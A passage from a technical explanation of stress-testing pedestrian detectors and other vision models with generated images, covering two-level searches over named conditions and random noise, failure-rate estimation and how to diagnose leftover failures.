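Suppose the original margin is 2.0, and either edit alone reduces it to 0.8. The predicted margin with both edits is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2.0 = −0.4, so the model should fail even if the edits don't interact. Only 16.5% of the joint failures with usable scores went beyond this prediction.

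The same test would be useful for named controls. Low sun and dark clothing might each lower a pedestrian detector's confidence by a fixed amount, neither enough to cause a miss alone, but together they could push it below the threshold. An engineer would still record the combination as the triggering condition, but would know that reducing either effect might prevent the failure.

Duan and colleagues classified the failures after finding them. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 180 joint failures into five types, with good agreement. The largest types were errors in linking attributes to objects (52 cases) and errors about spatial relations (46). These types describe the model's mistakes without identifying what in the image caused them, so nobody could search driving footage for "attribute linking errors" without running the model first.

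### Named controls outside, noise inside

Named controls and free variation can work together in a search with two levels. The outer level chooses a setting c of the named controls. The inner level redraws z many times at that setting and estimates the failure rate:

find c that makes p(c) as large as possible, where p(c) is the share of draws z for which s(G(c, z)) is below zero

The score s drops below zero when the system violates its requirement. The search returns a setting and its failure rate rather than a single failing image.

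For example, a tester could generate 100 images at each of 100 settings, or 10,000 in total. If the true failure rate were 10% at every setting, the worst setting would have an observed rate of around 18% by chance. The tester should therefore generate perhaps 1,000 new images for each of the few worst settings and report only the rates measured on the new images.

The inner level should draw z at random. Optimising z would find failures faster, but HyNeA's results suggest that it would find one at almost any setting, so the failures would reveal little about c. It could also find the generator's mistakes instead of perception failures. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) reports noise codes that give distorted images whatever the prompt, and others that give natural-looking images without the requested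 object.

Some failures will remain at settings that should be harmless, like the 3.1% with neither low sun nor dark clothing in the invented example. If this residual failure rate is high, there are several possible reasons, and each calls for a different check:

- The images may not show what the tester asked for. People can inspect a sample of the failures and of the successes, and the tester can recount without the invalid images.
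- Traces of the generator may disturb the system. The tester can repeat the test with another generator, or pass real photographs through the same generator without any intended change and see whether failures increase.
- The named controls may leave out an important condition. In that case, failing and passing images with the same setting should differ in some way that people can describe.
- The system may be unreliable in general. Small changes in z would then switch it between right and wrong answers, with no visible feature that separates the two.

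SEFAR found a 90.3% failure rate after background changes, and no named feature came close to it. These checks would be worthwhile in that case.

To look for a missing condition, the tester can still examine the failures and name what they have in common, but this is now easier because all the images have the same setting and the successes are available for comparison. Suppose the detector misses 260 pedestrians in 400 new images with low sun and dark clothing, and people notice that many of the missed pedestrians stand in front of a dark hedge. The tester makes the background a control and generates 200 images with a hedge and 200 with a light wall. If the detector fails on 90% of the first set and 40% of the second, the background explains 27% of the remaining variance within this group. If the two rates are about equal, the hedge was a coincidence.

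In this combination, a free search can find conditions that nobody had listed, such as a fly on a flower, and the outer level can then measure how much each one matters. The outer level can also specify rare settings, such as a Persian cat in snow, that random sampling would almost never produce. The combination needs many more images than a search for single failures, and it can only test conditions that the generator can draw.

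At some point, naming more conditions will stop helping to separate failures from successes on fresh images. The tester can still report the remaining failure rate, for example as "misses 3% of generated pedestrians in ordinary conditions, cause unknown". In ISO 21448 terms, this is evidence of a performance insufficiency with an unidentified triggering condition. Engineers can't design around it by avoiding particular situations, but they can look for it in recorded drives or require another sensor to detect pedestrians the camera misses.
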